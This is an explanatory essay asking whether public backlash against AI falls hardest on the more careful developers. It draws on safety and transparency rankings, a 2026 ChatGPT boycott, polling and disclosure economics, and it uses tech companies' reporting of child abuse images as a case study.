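# Does public backlash constrain careful AI developers more than reckless ones?

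## What is the claim, and which developers count as careful?

"Backlash" here means public hostility to artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences for the companies that build it, including boycotts, protests, hostile press coverage, lawsuits, official investigations and new laws. Many people who encourage backlash hope it will slow the industry down or make it behave better. But some people who take the dangers of AI seriously argue that the pressure will fall mainly on famous companies that admit their problems, that these companies are also the most careful, and that slowing them lets less careful rivals take the lead. This could happen without any work moving abroad, if enough customers switched from one American chatbot to another.

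Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Backlash against AI rises.
2. It lands hardest on developers that the public, the press and officials already know well, and that publish their own risks, test results and incidents before anyone else reveals them.
3. Those developers are also the more careful ones.
4. The pressure slows them down.
5. Less careful developers in the same country take their place, gaining their customers, staff, money or technical lead.

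The conclusion follows only if all five steps hold. It doesn't follow if backlash fades, if it hits careless firms just as hard, if famous firms are no more careful than obscure ones, if the firms under pressure carry on at the same speed, or if the business they lose goes to another careful firm. Chains like this are usually less likely to hold than they seem. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps held, should give the whole chain only about 33%.

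The word "hardest" can also mislead, because a company with hundreds of millions of users will attract more lawsuits than a startup with a few thousand, even if courts and the public treat them the same way. The relevant measure is the burden relative to the size of the firm and the harm it does. By that measure, the startup could easily be hit harder, since a legal bill that is minor for a very large company can put a startup out of business.

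### Where the argument comes from

The worry predates most of the backlash. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, recorded an early written version in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), where she collected reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI, most of which she wanted to dispute. One came from the blogger Scott Alexander. In her paraphrase, criticism from AI safety people mainly puts off the friendliest and most cautious AI companies, so "the reckless ones will get there first". She listed this next to a more familiar worry, that slowing AI in the United States lets people in other countries win an arms race. Alexander's worry could be true even if no foreign competitor existed.

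The setting in 2022 was rather different from a public backlash. Alexander's post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried in August, opens with an imaginary world in which oil companies and Greenpeace belong to the same "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of the pressure he had in mind was regulation, but some was as mild as glaring at a friend who takes a job making AI more powerful. Glaring would affect only the friendly companies, because a firm whose staff have no friends in the safety community has no reason to care what that community thinks. Angry customers, courts and legislators can reach those firms too, so the 2022 argument doesn't automatically apply to a public backlash.

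In later notes on *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander explained that he had meant the post as an overview of different opinions, so he was not defending the objection either. He asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI and wrote in March 2023 that he was "not against it".

A little over three years after Grace's essay, Anthropic, a leading developer, included a similar argument in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic described a collective action problem in which one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others continue without strong ones. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused, and others like it, could no longer carry out safety research. The company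 gave this as its reason for no longer promising to meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry regardless of what its rivals did. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy supports the backlash argument less than it may appear to. In Anthropic's account, the careful developer slows down because it decides to pause, not because of public anger, and the rivals who overtake it could be anywhere in the world. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in not being the company that stops. The policy is evidence that a developer fears the last two steps of the argument, but Anthropic itself acknowledges that it is not evidence that they have happened.

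The size of the effect matters as well as whether it exists. Grace suspected that people who think about AI risk have a bad habit of treating any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong. If pressure slowed a careful firm by a week and sent one customer in a hundred to a worse rival, every step of the argument would be true, but very little would have changed.

### How outsiders grade developers

Testing any of this requires knowing which developers are careful, and a company's description of itself isn't enough to establish that. The nearest thing to a public ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk. This fourth edition covers nine developers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential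 safety (plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then gave letter grades against an absolute standard, each in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three firms failed. The order had changed since the previous edition, in winter 2025, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh.

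*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford and three other universities, is narrower and grades only how much each company discloses about its flagship model. Its 100 indicators cover the training data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model's properties and risks, and its use and effects on society. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports on themselves, down from 74% the year before, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to collect the material themselves.

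The average score fell from 58 to 41, though part of the fall may be because the researchers rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. The companies fell into three clusters, with averages of 78, 36 and 15.

The two sets of results overlap only in part:

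| Developer | Safety grade from Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Disclosure score from Stanford CRFM, December 2025 | Flagship weights in Stanford's 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | middle cluster | closed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | middle cluster | closed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | middle cluster (as Google) | closed |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 31 | open |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | no score | no entry |
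| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | 26 | open |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 14 | closed |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 32 | open |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 18 | closed |
| IBM | no grade | 95 | open |
| AI21 Labs | no grade | 66 | open |
| Midjourney | no grade | 14 | closed |

### Careful, visible, transparent, open-weight

Carefulness, visibility, openness and transparency are different properties, though people often talk as though good companies had all of them. Here, a developer is careful if its safety practices score well relative to other developers' in outside assessments. It is visible if the public, the press and officials know it well. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes openness from transparency. A model is open if anyone can obtain its weights, the trained numbers that make it work, while a company is transparent if it tells the public a good deal about its practices.

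xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, is visible without being careful. It has one of the most famous owners in the world, a failing safety grade and a disclosure score of 14. If fame alone drew the pressure, xAI should get plenty of it.

Anthropic is careful compared with its rivals, but it is not especially transparent by Stanford's standard. It did not prepare its own report in 2025 and scored in the middle group. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a B+ for information sharing, the best mark any firm received in any domain. The ratings differ because the two groups look for different things. The institute gives credit for publishing a chatbot's standing instructions, setting out how a model should behave, and reporting serious incidents, among other things. Much of Stanford's list concerns training data, computing power and energy. Either kind of disclosure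 can bring trouble (a list of training data could help someone suing over copyright), but the argument about self-disclosing firms is mostly about safety disclosures.

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, finished in Stanford's top cluster for transparency with IBM and AI21 Labs, though few people outside the industry will have heard of it. Wan and colleagues found that firms selling to other businesses disclose considerably more than firms with consumer products. In the second step of the argument, "visible" and "self-disclosing" are taken to describe the same group of companies, but on Stanford's broad measure of disclosure they mostly describe different ones.

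The Chinese developer DeepSeek lets anyone download its flagship model, but it isn't transparent, scoring only 32 on Stanford's transparency index. The five open-weight developers in the index outscore the eight closed ones on average, but that is because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, and their open models have far more influence.

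Knowing whether a developer releases open weights isn't enough to tell how careful it is. Z.ai, another Chinese firm with open models, finished slightly above xAI, whose flagship was closed. The same company can also be labeled open in one source and closed in another. Stanford's researchers counted Mistral's flagship as closed in 2025, whereas a July 2026 AFP report, published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, describes the French company as a developer of open models.

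### The trouble with grading what firms publish

A developer could test its models thoroughly, guard them well, fix the problems it finds and publish nothing. Stanford's researchers would rightly score it near zero, because they set out to measure disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's safety reviewers would probably fail it too, which would be a mistake. The institute acknowledges that, because companies control what they disclose, its staff struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice and have to assume that official reports are truthful. Some of its indicators don't concern safety practice at all, such as whether a company completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

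Stanford's average score rose from 37 in 2023, when the researchers relied on what companies had already made public, to 58 in 2024, when they asked companies for reports. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and for three firms (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer) this information was worth roughly half of all their points. Most of the gain came from companies writing things down, though some may also have improved their practices in those few months.

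If reviewers reward firms for publishing, firms that disclose their practices will look more careful than silent ones whether or not they are. This makes the third step of the backlash argument partly circular, because the reviewers' ratings would partly create the correlation it needs.

A rough calculation from the published grades suggests that the information-sharing domain distorts the ranking little on its own. Without it, Anthropic's 2.66 falls to about 2.5, but Anthropic stays first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral stay at the bottom. This is a weak test, because the other five domains also rely on company documents. The current-harms domain offers a better one, because several of its indicators are benchmarks, which outsiders can run on a model however little its maker discloses. Anthropic led there too, with a B-, and xAI and Mistral failed again. But the Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba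 each received a C-, ahead of Meta's D-, although Meta beats them both overall. The low standing of xAI and Mistral therefore seems to reflect more than a lack of disclosure, and Z.ai and Alibaba may be somewhat more careful than their overall grades imply.

The grades also leave out obscure startups that might gain customers or staff from a company under pressure. The institute chooses companies that have the most capable models, or that have a record of building them and are still investing in new ones. The tables therefore don't show whether such a startup would be more or less careful than the company it replaced.

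### Whether any leading developer is careful

Many critics would reject the word "careful" for every company on the list, and the institute's reviewers come close to this view. The best grade in existential safety was a D+, and the panel judged the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". The four top-placed companies had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models came near certain danger thresholds. The South Korean journalist 민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, complained that companies were backing away from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, which placed first, for "questionable military engagements".

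Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar verdict by a different method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, the most careful developer by this measure, scored only 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A hypothetical company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 54%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they caution that a company's written commitments may not match what it does.

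Some people who worry about AI go further and argue that a company racing to build ever more powerful systems isn't careful in any sense that counts, however many test results it publishes. They think its safety team mostly helps it recruit idealists and delay stricter rules. Mistral, by contrast, told AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, though Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response.

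The critics mostly judge whether developers are careful enough, but the backlash argument requires only that some are more careful than others. The scores of 2.66 and 0.33 are more than two full letter grades apart. How much that gap matters depends on how much danger a partial effort removes, which none of these scorecards measures. If a C+ developer would be almost as likely as an F developer to cause a catastrophe, little is lost when the F developer takes the lead, and slowing the C+ developer may be worthwhile for the delay alone. If ordinary precautions prevent most of the harm, the same change of leader could do a great deal of damage.

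The contrast is also narrower within the United States than in the full table. Five of the nine developers are American, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are Chinese and Mistral is French. Of the American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score between 2.0 and 2.7, Meta scores 1.32 and xAI scores 0.65. The domestic version of the argument works only if pressure on the first three ends up helping Meta, xAI or an ungraded startup.

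## Do campaigners and the public aim at the best-behaved firms?

A campaign group with a small staff can't take on nine AI developers at once, so it has to choose among them, as do journalists and officials. Researchers call this choice target selection. If people went after whichever firm behaved worst, the second step of the backlash argument would be false, and public anger would mostly fall on the firms that supporters of backlash want it to reach.

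### Why a campaign might pick a careful firm

Fame is the most obvious reason to target a firm. A protest outside OpenAI's headquarters makes the news and raises the campaigners' profile, while one outside an unknown startup gets little coverage. Customers can also easily leave famous consumer brands. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, cite Greenpeace's 1995 boycott of Shell over the Brent Spar oil platform, which succeeded partly because drivers could buy fuel elsewhere. Leaving a chatbot is even easier. But fame could equally lead campaigners to target Meta or Elon Musk.

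Campaigners also prefer targets they can win against. A company whose staff already worry about the dangers of AI, and whose managers have said so in public, will probably give way sooner than one whose owner enjoys a fight. This does give campaigners a reason to target careful developers.

Critics can also accuse the four top-graded developers of hypocritically going back on their pledges to pause, a charge they can't make against a company that never promised anything.

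A careful firm could therefore attract pressure without having done anything worse than its rivals. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from older industries.

### Evidence from other industries

Using data on corporate boycotts, King and McDonnell (2015) found in *Good Firms, Good Targets* that companies that had tried to build a reputable, socially responsible image were more likely to face a boycott. This fits the prediction that good works expose a company, because people expect more of it and notice when it falls short. The paper tested that prediction against the opposite one, that good works protect a company by earning activists' goodwill. King and McDonnell suggest that activists also pick reputable firms to draw more attention to their cause.

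King and McDonnell's result is good evidence that firms that advertise their virtue get boycotted, but much weaker evidence that virtuous firms do, which is what the backlash argument needs. They measured responsibility by the good works that a company had announced in the previous six months. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper for the academic review site Jotwell, pointed out that such announcements might be a poor guide to a firm's behaviour, in which case the activists may have seen through them. Similarly, an AI developer that talks constantly about responsibility isn't necessarily one that outsiders grade well.

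Breitinger and Bonardi instead used an outside assessment of social performance, whether a company was on the Dow Jones Sustainability Index. They matched 451 very large companies with 8,054 criticisms that appeared online or in the media between 2006 and 2009, then estimated what made a company more likely to face criticism in a given year. Owning one of the world's top brands raised the probability by 17%, while being on the index raised it by only 5%. The 5% figure is uncertain because the underlying estimate is about 1.6 times its standard error. For severe criticism, such as an accusation of endangering customers' health, the effect of owning a top brand remained, but they found no significant effect of being on the index.

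They also checked whether companies that disclosed their carbon footprints drew more criticism, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence that companies aren't penalized for openness, though publishing routine emissions figures is very different from admitting that an AI system broke into somebody's network.

Campaigners seem to target larger firms more reliably than dirtier ones, though pollution also matters. In *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, Lenox and Eesley (2009) studied American environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003. According to Breitinger and Bonardi's summary, the data covered 552 campaigns against 273 firms. Campaigners were less likely to target small, little-known firms and more likely to target firms in polluting industries. Lenox and Eesley also argued that campaigners prefer firms that are short of cash,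 because such firms can't afford the lawyers and publicists to fight back. If so, being a startup gives a firm little protection once campaigners have noticed it.

The clearest sign that bad behaviour attracts pressure comes from shareholders. Breitinger and Bonardi describe a study in which Rehbein, Waddock and Graves analysed 1,944 shareholder resolutions on labour and the environment at 600 American firms in the 1990s. Firms with worse social records received significantly more resolutions. Shareholders have money at stake and may study a company more closely than boycotters do. The public can't file resolutions at a private startup because it can't buy the shares.

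The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child came closest to comparing firms that were equally open to blame, in a study of 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies during the anti-sweatshop campaigns of 1993 to 2000. Bartley said in Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) that campaigners could credibly have accused nearly all the large clothing firms of benefiting from sweatshops. Campaigners targeted only about a quarter of the companies in the sample. Size, a prominent brand and a good reputation each made a company a likelier target, and a company with all three was "nearly guaranteed" to face a campaign. Campaigners pursued Liz Claiborne over its suppliers in Central America. They did not target Tultex, a sportswear maker with a weak brand, although it bought from a Mexican factory much like one that supplied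 Liz Claiborne.

The famous firms were not necessarily cleaner. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he and Child suspected companies built around their brands of being "more ruthless than the others" towards suppliers. They hadn't measured this, but if they were right, campaigners who chose targets by fame hit some of the worst offenders more or less by accident.

McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) tracked activists' dealings with 300 large firms over fifteen years. In *Taking Aim*, they argue that the most receptive and the most resistant firms attract more campaigns than those in between, because receptive firms are easy to win concessions from and resistant ones are easy to cast as villains. If this holds for AI, a developer that gives ground to its critics and one that taunts them should both expect trouble. But the theory is about how firms treat activists, not how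 carefully they work, and a developer could run excellent safety tests while ignoring every petition.

### The QuitGPT boycott

Several prominent AI protests have targeted the companies ranked highest on safety. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London, demanding that the companies stop racing to build more powerful AI. The QuitGPT boycott of 2026 targeted OpenAI. These protests are what the backlash argument would predict, though a few well-known cases aren't a representative sample.

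The QuitGPT boycott began in January, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, and gained a lot of attention at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on a classified US Department of Defense network. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reported that the boycott's organisers accused OpenAI of putting profit ahead of safety and planned a protest outside its headquarters. OpenAI's fame made it a convenient target, but the boycotters also objected to something specific that it had done and its closest rival had declined to do.

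Many users left ChatGPT, at least for a few days. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. ChatGPT's American downloads fell 13% that day, while downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose 51%. A second analytics firm, Appfigures, put Claude's increase at 88%. By 2 March, Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

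These figures probably make the boycott look bigger than it was. Four times the usual number of uninstalls can still be a small fraction of all users. Tech Newsday reports the campaign's claim that more than 1.5 million people took action, but this includes anyone who shared a boycott message. A third analytics firm, Similarweb, estimated that Claude's weekly downloads in the United States were about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that the defence dispute might not be the only cause.

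Past boycotts also give some reason to doubt that OpenAI lost much money. Brayden King, who worked on both the boycott and activism studies above, said in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". Boycotts usually threaten a company's reputation instead. According to the Kellogg School of Management, King studied 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005 that national newspapers had covered, and about a quarter won a concession. That is a decent success rate, though boycotts that newspapers ignored presumably did worse.

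In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), conducted nearly four months after the surge, 45% of American adults who had heard of at least one AI tool said they had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, and 9% said they had used Claude. ChatGPT still had about five times as many users, though we can't tell from a single survey how many of Claude's new users stayed.

The boycott targeted OpenAI, which has the second-best safety grade, and customers moved to Claude, whose maker has the best. This fits the claim that pressure falls on famous and comparatively careful firms, but it is a counterexample to the claim that less careful rivals gain the customers.

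The boycott does not show that consumers reliably reward safety. The boycotters were reacting to a military contract, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers faulted Anthropic for its own military engagements. A firm with poor safety testing could have won some of the same customers by turning down the same deal. The government also blacklisted Anthropic for its refusal.

### Can people tell AI companies apart?

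Most of the public has never joined an AI boycott, so it helps to know whether ordinary people have heard of each developer and what they think of it. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies they had heard of. Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the companies' AI tools in June. The table shows both sets of results beside the safety grades from July.

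| Developer | Safety grade | Had heard of the company | Had heard of its AI tool | Had used the tool in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 47% | 51% (Claude) | 9% |
| OpenAI | C | 74% | 90% (ChatGPT) | 45% |
| Google | C | 96% | 83% (Gemini) | 46% |
| Meta | D+ | at least 92% | 67% (Meta AI / Llama) | 11% |
| xAI | F | 15% | 51% (Grok) | 8% |
| DeepSeek | F | 42% | 31% (DeepSeek) | 3% |

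A firm's fame is not closely related to how careful it is. About half of American voters hadn't heard of Anthropic, which has the best grade, while nearly all had heard of Meta, which has a much worse one. If fame alone decided who came under pressure, Google, Meta and OpenAI would face most of it and Anthropic relatively little. xAI looks obscure under its corporate name alone, but half of adults recognised it when Verasight listed that name with Grok and Elon Musk.

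For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April. Most had little to say about any particular AI company. Among the rest, Palantir, a data-analysis company, and xAI attracted the most negative comments, while several people praised Anthropic for its position on military and surveillance uses. Opinions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, depended mainly on what people already thought of Elon Musk.

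The interviewers then told people that Grok had generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. The most common response, from 34%, was outrage and disgust, and 13% said they hadn't heard about it. Those who were outraged may have had nothing against xAI before hearing this description. Still, the answers suggest that carelessness doesn't protect a developer from public anger once people learn what it did.

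Company reputations follow a similar pattern. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the companies most on Americans' minds. Sherwood News listed Meta and X Corp., Musk's social media company, among those that Americans viewed less favourably. On its face, the public's ranking is roughly similar to the safety reviewers'.

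The resemblance may be partly coincidental. People rated only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with (Axios, 2026), so Anthropic's good score leaves out everyone who had never heard of it. People may also dislike Meta and X because of social media rather than AI. The pollsters collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, mostly before the QuitGPT surge, so the surge can't explain much of OpenAI's low rank. Party politics might explain some of it, since OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of one point in 2024.

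### Blaming AI as a whole

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher who launched a public database of AI incidents, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that, unless governments collect good safety statistics, even the most responsible company in the sector will take the blame for harm caused by the least responsible one. On this view, careful firms can be blamed without being singled out, because people can't tell them from the others.

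A lot of public opinion fits McGregor's account. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which Fortune (2026) reported in March, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one. Verasight found that 37% of adults thought AI companies did more harm than good, against 27% who thought the reverse. Only 9% thought the regulations AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they are mainly meant to help the companies. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% didn't know enough to say. Anthropic's relatively good safety grade doesn't seem to have won it much trust.

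Some forms of backlash hardly distinguish between companies. Residents who fear that a data centre will raise their electricity bills have little reason to care whose model runs inside it. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites Heatmap Pro figures showing a record number of data centre cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, amid local resistance. Such opposition should hurt the developers that need the most computing power, whatever their safety practices. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, warned investors in its prospectus that social unrest over AI could harm its business. Companies list many remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning is only weak evidence that the backlash will reach SpaceX as well as its rivals.

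If the public blames all AI developers alike, careful firms have a legitimate grievance, but it doesn't follow that backlash constrains them more than reckless ones. If every developer loses the same proportion of its customers and data centres, none gains ground on the others. Shared blame does weaken the incentive to be careful, because a company that spends heavily on safety is blamed as much as one that spends nothing.

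Hostility towards big companies is more likely to change which firms lead. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported a survey in which seven in ten Americans held that view. The Little Tech Association, a group of about 200 technology companies, commissioned the survey. A small AI firm could gain from anger at large ones even if its own practices were worse, and groups like this have a strong incentive to encourage it.

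McGregor can't be entirely right, since the people who moved from ChatGPT to Claude told two AI companies apart. Probably only a fairly small group follows the companies closely enough to punish one and reward another, while most people just have a view about AI in general. The small group can move subscriptions, but the larger one decides elections and can stop data centres, and McGregor's statistics would have to reach that larger group. He compares AI with aviation, where customers trust the industry because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. An equivalent for AI would depend heavily on companies reporting their own failures, including ones that nobody else would have discovered.

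## Why can reporting a problem cost a firm more than staying silent?

A company that reports a failure nobody else knows about faces immediate consequences, such as bad headlines, questions from officials and perhaps a lawsuit. If it stays silent, it avoids them unless a leaker, a journalist or an outside researcher exposes the failure. The consequences are then usually worse than if the company had reported it, because the company has hidden something as well as done something wrong.

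If the company cares only about its own costs, it reports when

d < q × F

where d is the cost of reporting, F is the cost of being exposed after staying silent, and q is the chance of exposure.

Suppose that reporting a problem costs a company $10 million (d) and being exposed after staying silent costs it $40 million (F). If the chance of exposure is q, silence costs $40 million × q on average, which is more than the cost of reporting only if q exceeds 25%. A company that puts its chance of exposure at 20% will stay silent. If something lowers d to $4 million, the threshold falls to 10%, and the same company will report.

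The disclosure penalty is the extra cost a firm bears for reporting a problem instead of staying silent. With a 10% chance of exposure and the original numbers, silence costs 4 on average and reporting costs 10, so the penalty is 6.

Real managers don't calculate this neatly. Some will report a problem because they think they should, or because they hate the idea of waiting for a scandal. Others will give less weight to a scandal that would probably break after they had left the company. But the formula does show that the more likely a problem is to be exposed anyway, the less a firm loses by reporting it rather than staying silent.

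### Companies that look harder find more

The formula assumes that the company already knows about the problem. Often it knows only because it went looking.

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One monitors its systems well, and detects and reports eight. The other barely monitors its systems, and detects and reports one. The public will probably conclude that the first developer is far more dangerous, although both had ten incidents. If each report does 10 units of harm to the developer that makes it, the first suffers 80 units. The second suffers 10, plus the harm from any of its other nine incidents that outsiders find.

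Anyone who knew that the first developer catches 80% of its incidents and the second catches 10% could work out that each had ten. But a company can't easily know what share of its incidents it misses, and the public doesn't know it.

This gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Suppose the chance of exposure is 30%, and an exposed firm loses 40 if it knew about the problem but only 20 if it didn't, since nobody can accuse it of a cover-up. A firm that knows about the problem should report it, because it loses 10 by reporting and an average of 12 by staying silent. But a firm that never looked loses an average of only 6. Looking therefore leaves the firm worse off by 4, unless finding the problem lets it prevent more than 4 in future losses.

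Harsher punishment for cover-ups doesn't remove the incentive to avoid looking for problems. It gives firms that know about a problem more reason to report it, but it doesn't affect firms that never looked. Lowering d to 4 does help, because a firm then loses less by reporting a problem than by never looking for one.

### Why silence should look bad, and often doesn't

Economists have a good argument that none of this should happen. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that customers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. If companies' safety results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and customers assume a silent company scores 50, every company above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then realise that the companies still silent must be below 50, so they assume a score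 of 25, and every company above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing.

If the public reasoned like this, careful developers would have little to fear from openness, because people would assume that their silent rivals were worse. But the argument holds only if publishing is cheap and outsiders can check what a company publishes, notice when it publishes nothing, and know that it has results to publish. Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that when investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, managers with bad news can hide among those who know nothing.

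AI incidents don't meet these conditions well. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none, failed to detect them, or hidden them, and few outsiders can tell which. Specialists do penalize silence. The Future of Life Institute and Stanford, for example, give secretive firms low grades in their rankings. But much of the public hasn't heard of some leading developers, and so won't notice what those developers haven't published.

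Governments can try to make reporting worthwhile instead. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes a scheme in which people who confess pay slightly less than the average penalty they would expect for staying silent. If silence carries a 25% chance of a fine of 40, someone who confesses pays just under 10. Wrongdoers still expect to lose about 10, so the law deters them as much as before. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authorities save money because they don't have to catch people who confess, and that those people face a certain penalty rather than a gamble.

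In AI, though, a regulator controls only part of d. If headlines and lost customers cost a developer 6, the developer will report only if the fine is below 4. If they cost 12, it won't report even if there is no fine.

Campaigners can also make firms less open by punishing partial disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) models a firm that chooses what to publish about its environmental record, when activists may audit it and penalise it for publishing the good parts while hiding the bad. The threat leads some firms to publish everything, but under certain conditions it leads a firm to publish less, because saying nothing is safer than giving an incomplete account. A developer whose safety report attracts complaints about what it left out can likewise write a fuller report or stop publishing reports.

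This is a theoretical result, and openness doesn't always attract trouble in practice, as Breitinger and Bonardi's findings on carbon footprints suggest.

### Counting reports of child abuse images

Technology companies' reports of child sexual abuse images are the clearest real example of the counting problem. Federal law requires American companies to report such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house, once they learn of them. It doesn't require companies to search for them, as Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, explained in The Markup's *Decrypting Apple's Plan to Scan Photos on Your Phone* (2021).

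Facebook filed 20,307,216 reports in 2020, including Instagram's, according to Business Insider. Apple filed 265. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in The Loop (2021), thought smartphones almost certainly held more photos than social networks did. He attributed the gap in reports to Facebook scanning the images people sent through its service, while Apple looked at neither people's phones nor its own cloud storage. Stamos agreed that no automated system would produce only about 200 reports.

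Some of the press treated a high count of reports as a sign of a bigger problem. The Daily Beast's *Facebook a Hotbed of 'Child Sexual Abuse Material' With 20.3 Million Reports* contrasted Facebook with the owner of Pornhub, which had only 13,000. NCMEC's *Rise in Online Enticement and Other Trends* (2021), published the same day, warned that a high count can reflect a large number of users or a thorough search. Facebook had announced in 2019 that it had removed nearly 750,000 Instagram posts showing child exploitation in three months. According to Abril's *Facebook Removed Nearly 750,000 Instagram Posts Showing Child Exploitation* (2019), Mark Zuckerberg denied that the figures meant Facebook had a bigger problem than similar services and said they showed that "we're working harder to identify this".

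Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in this interpretation, and a social network isn't the same as a phone. Facebook may well have had more of this material than Apple did. Google is a better comparison because it also makes phone software and stores people's photos. Google filed 1.47 million reports in 2023 and Apple filed 267, according to *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years* (Maruf, 2026). Differences between their customers are unlikely to explain all of that 5,500-fold gap.

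In 2021 Apple announced that it would check iPhone photos for child sexual abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud. The Markup reported that NCMEC called the plan "a game changer", but more than 7,500 people signed an open letter against it, and a leading digital rights group called it a backdoor into people's private lives. Apple abandoned the plan. The critics were worried about surveillance, not about how many images Apple would find, so this wasn't strictly a penalty for disclosure. Still, after years of barely searching for these images, Apple came under attack for proposing to look for them.

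Apple's low count eventually became a problem for it too. Apple had filed 205 reports in 2019, so its total barely changed in four years while its rivals filed millions. In 2024 a British children's charity accused Apple of underreporting, according to Engadget's *Apple accused of underreporting suspected CSAM on its platforms*. In February 2026 West Virginia's attorney general sued Apple and cited the 267 reports as evidence against it, Maruf reported.

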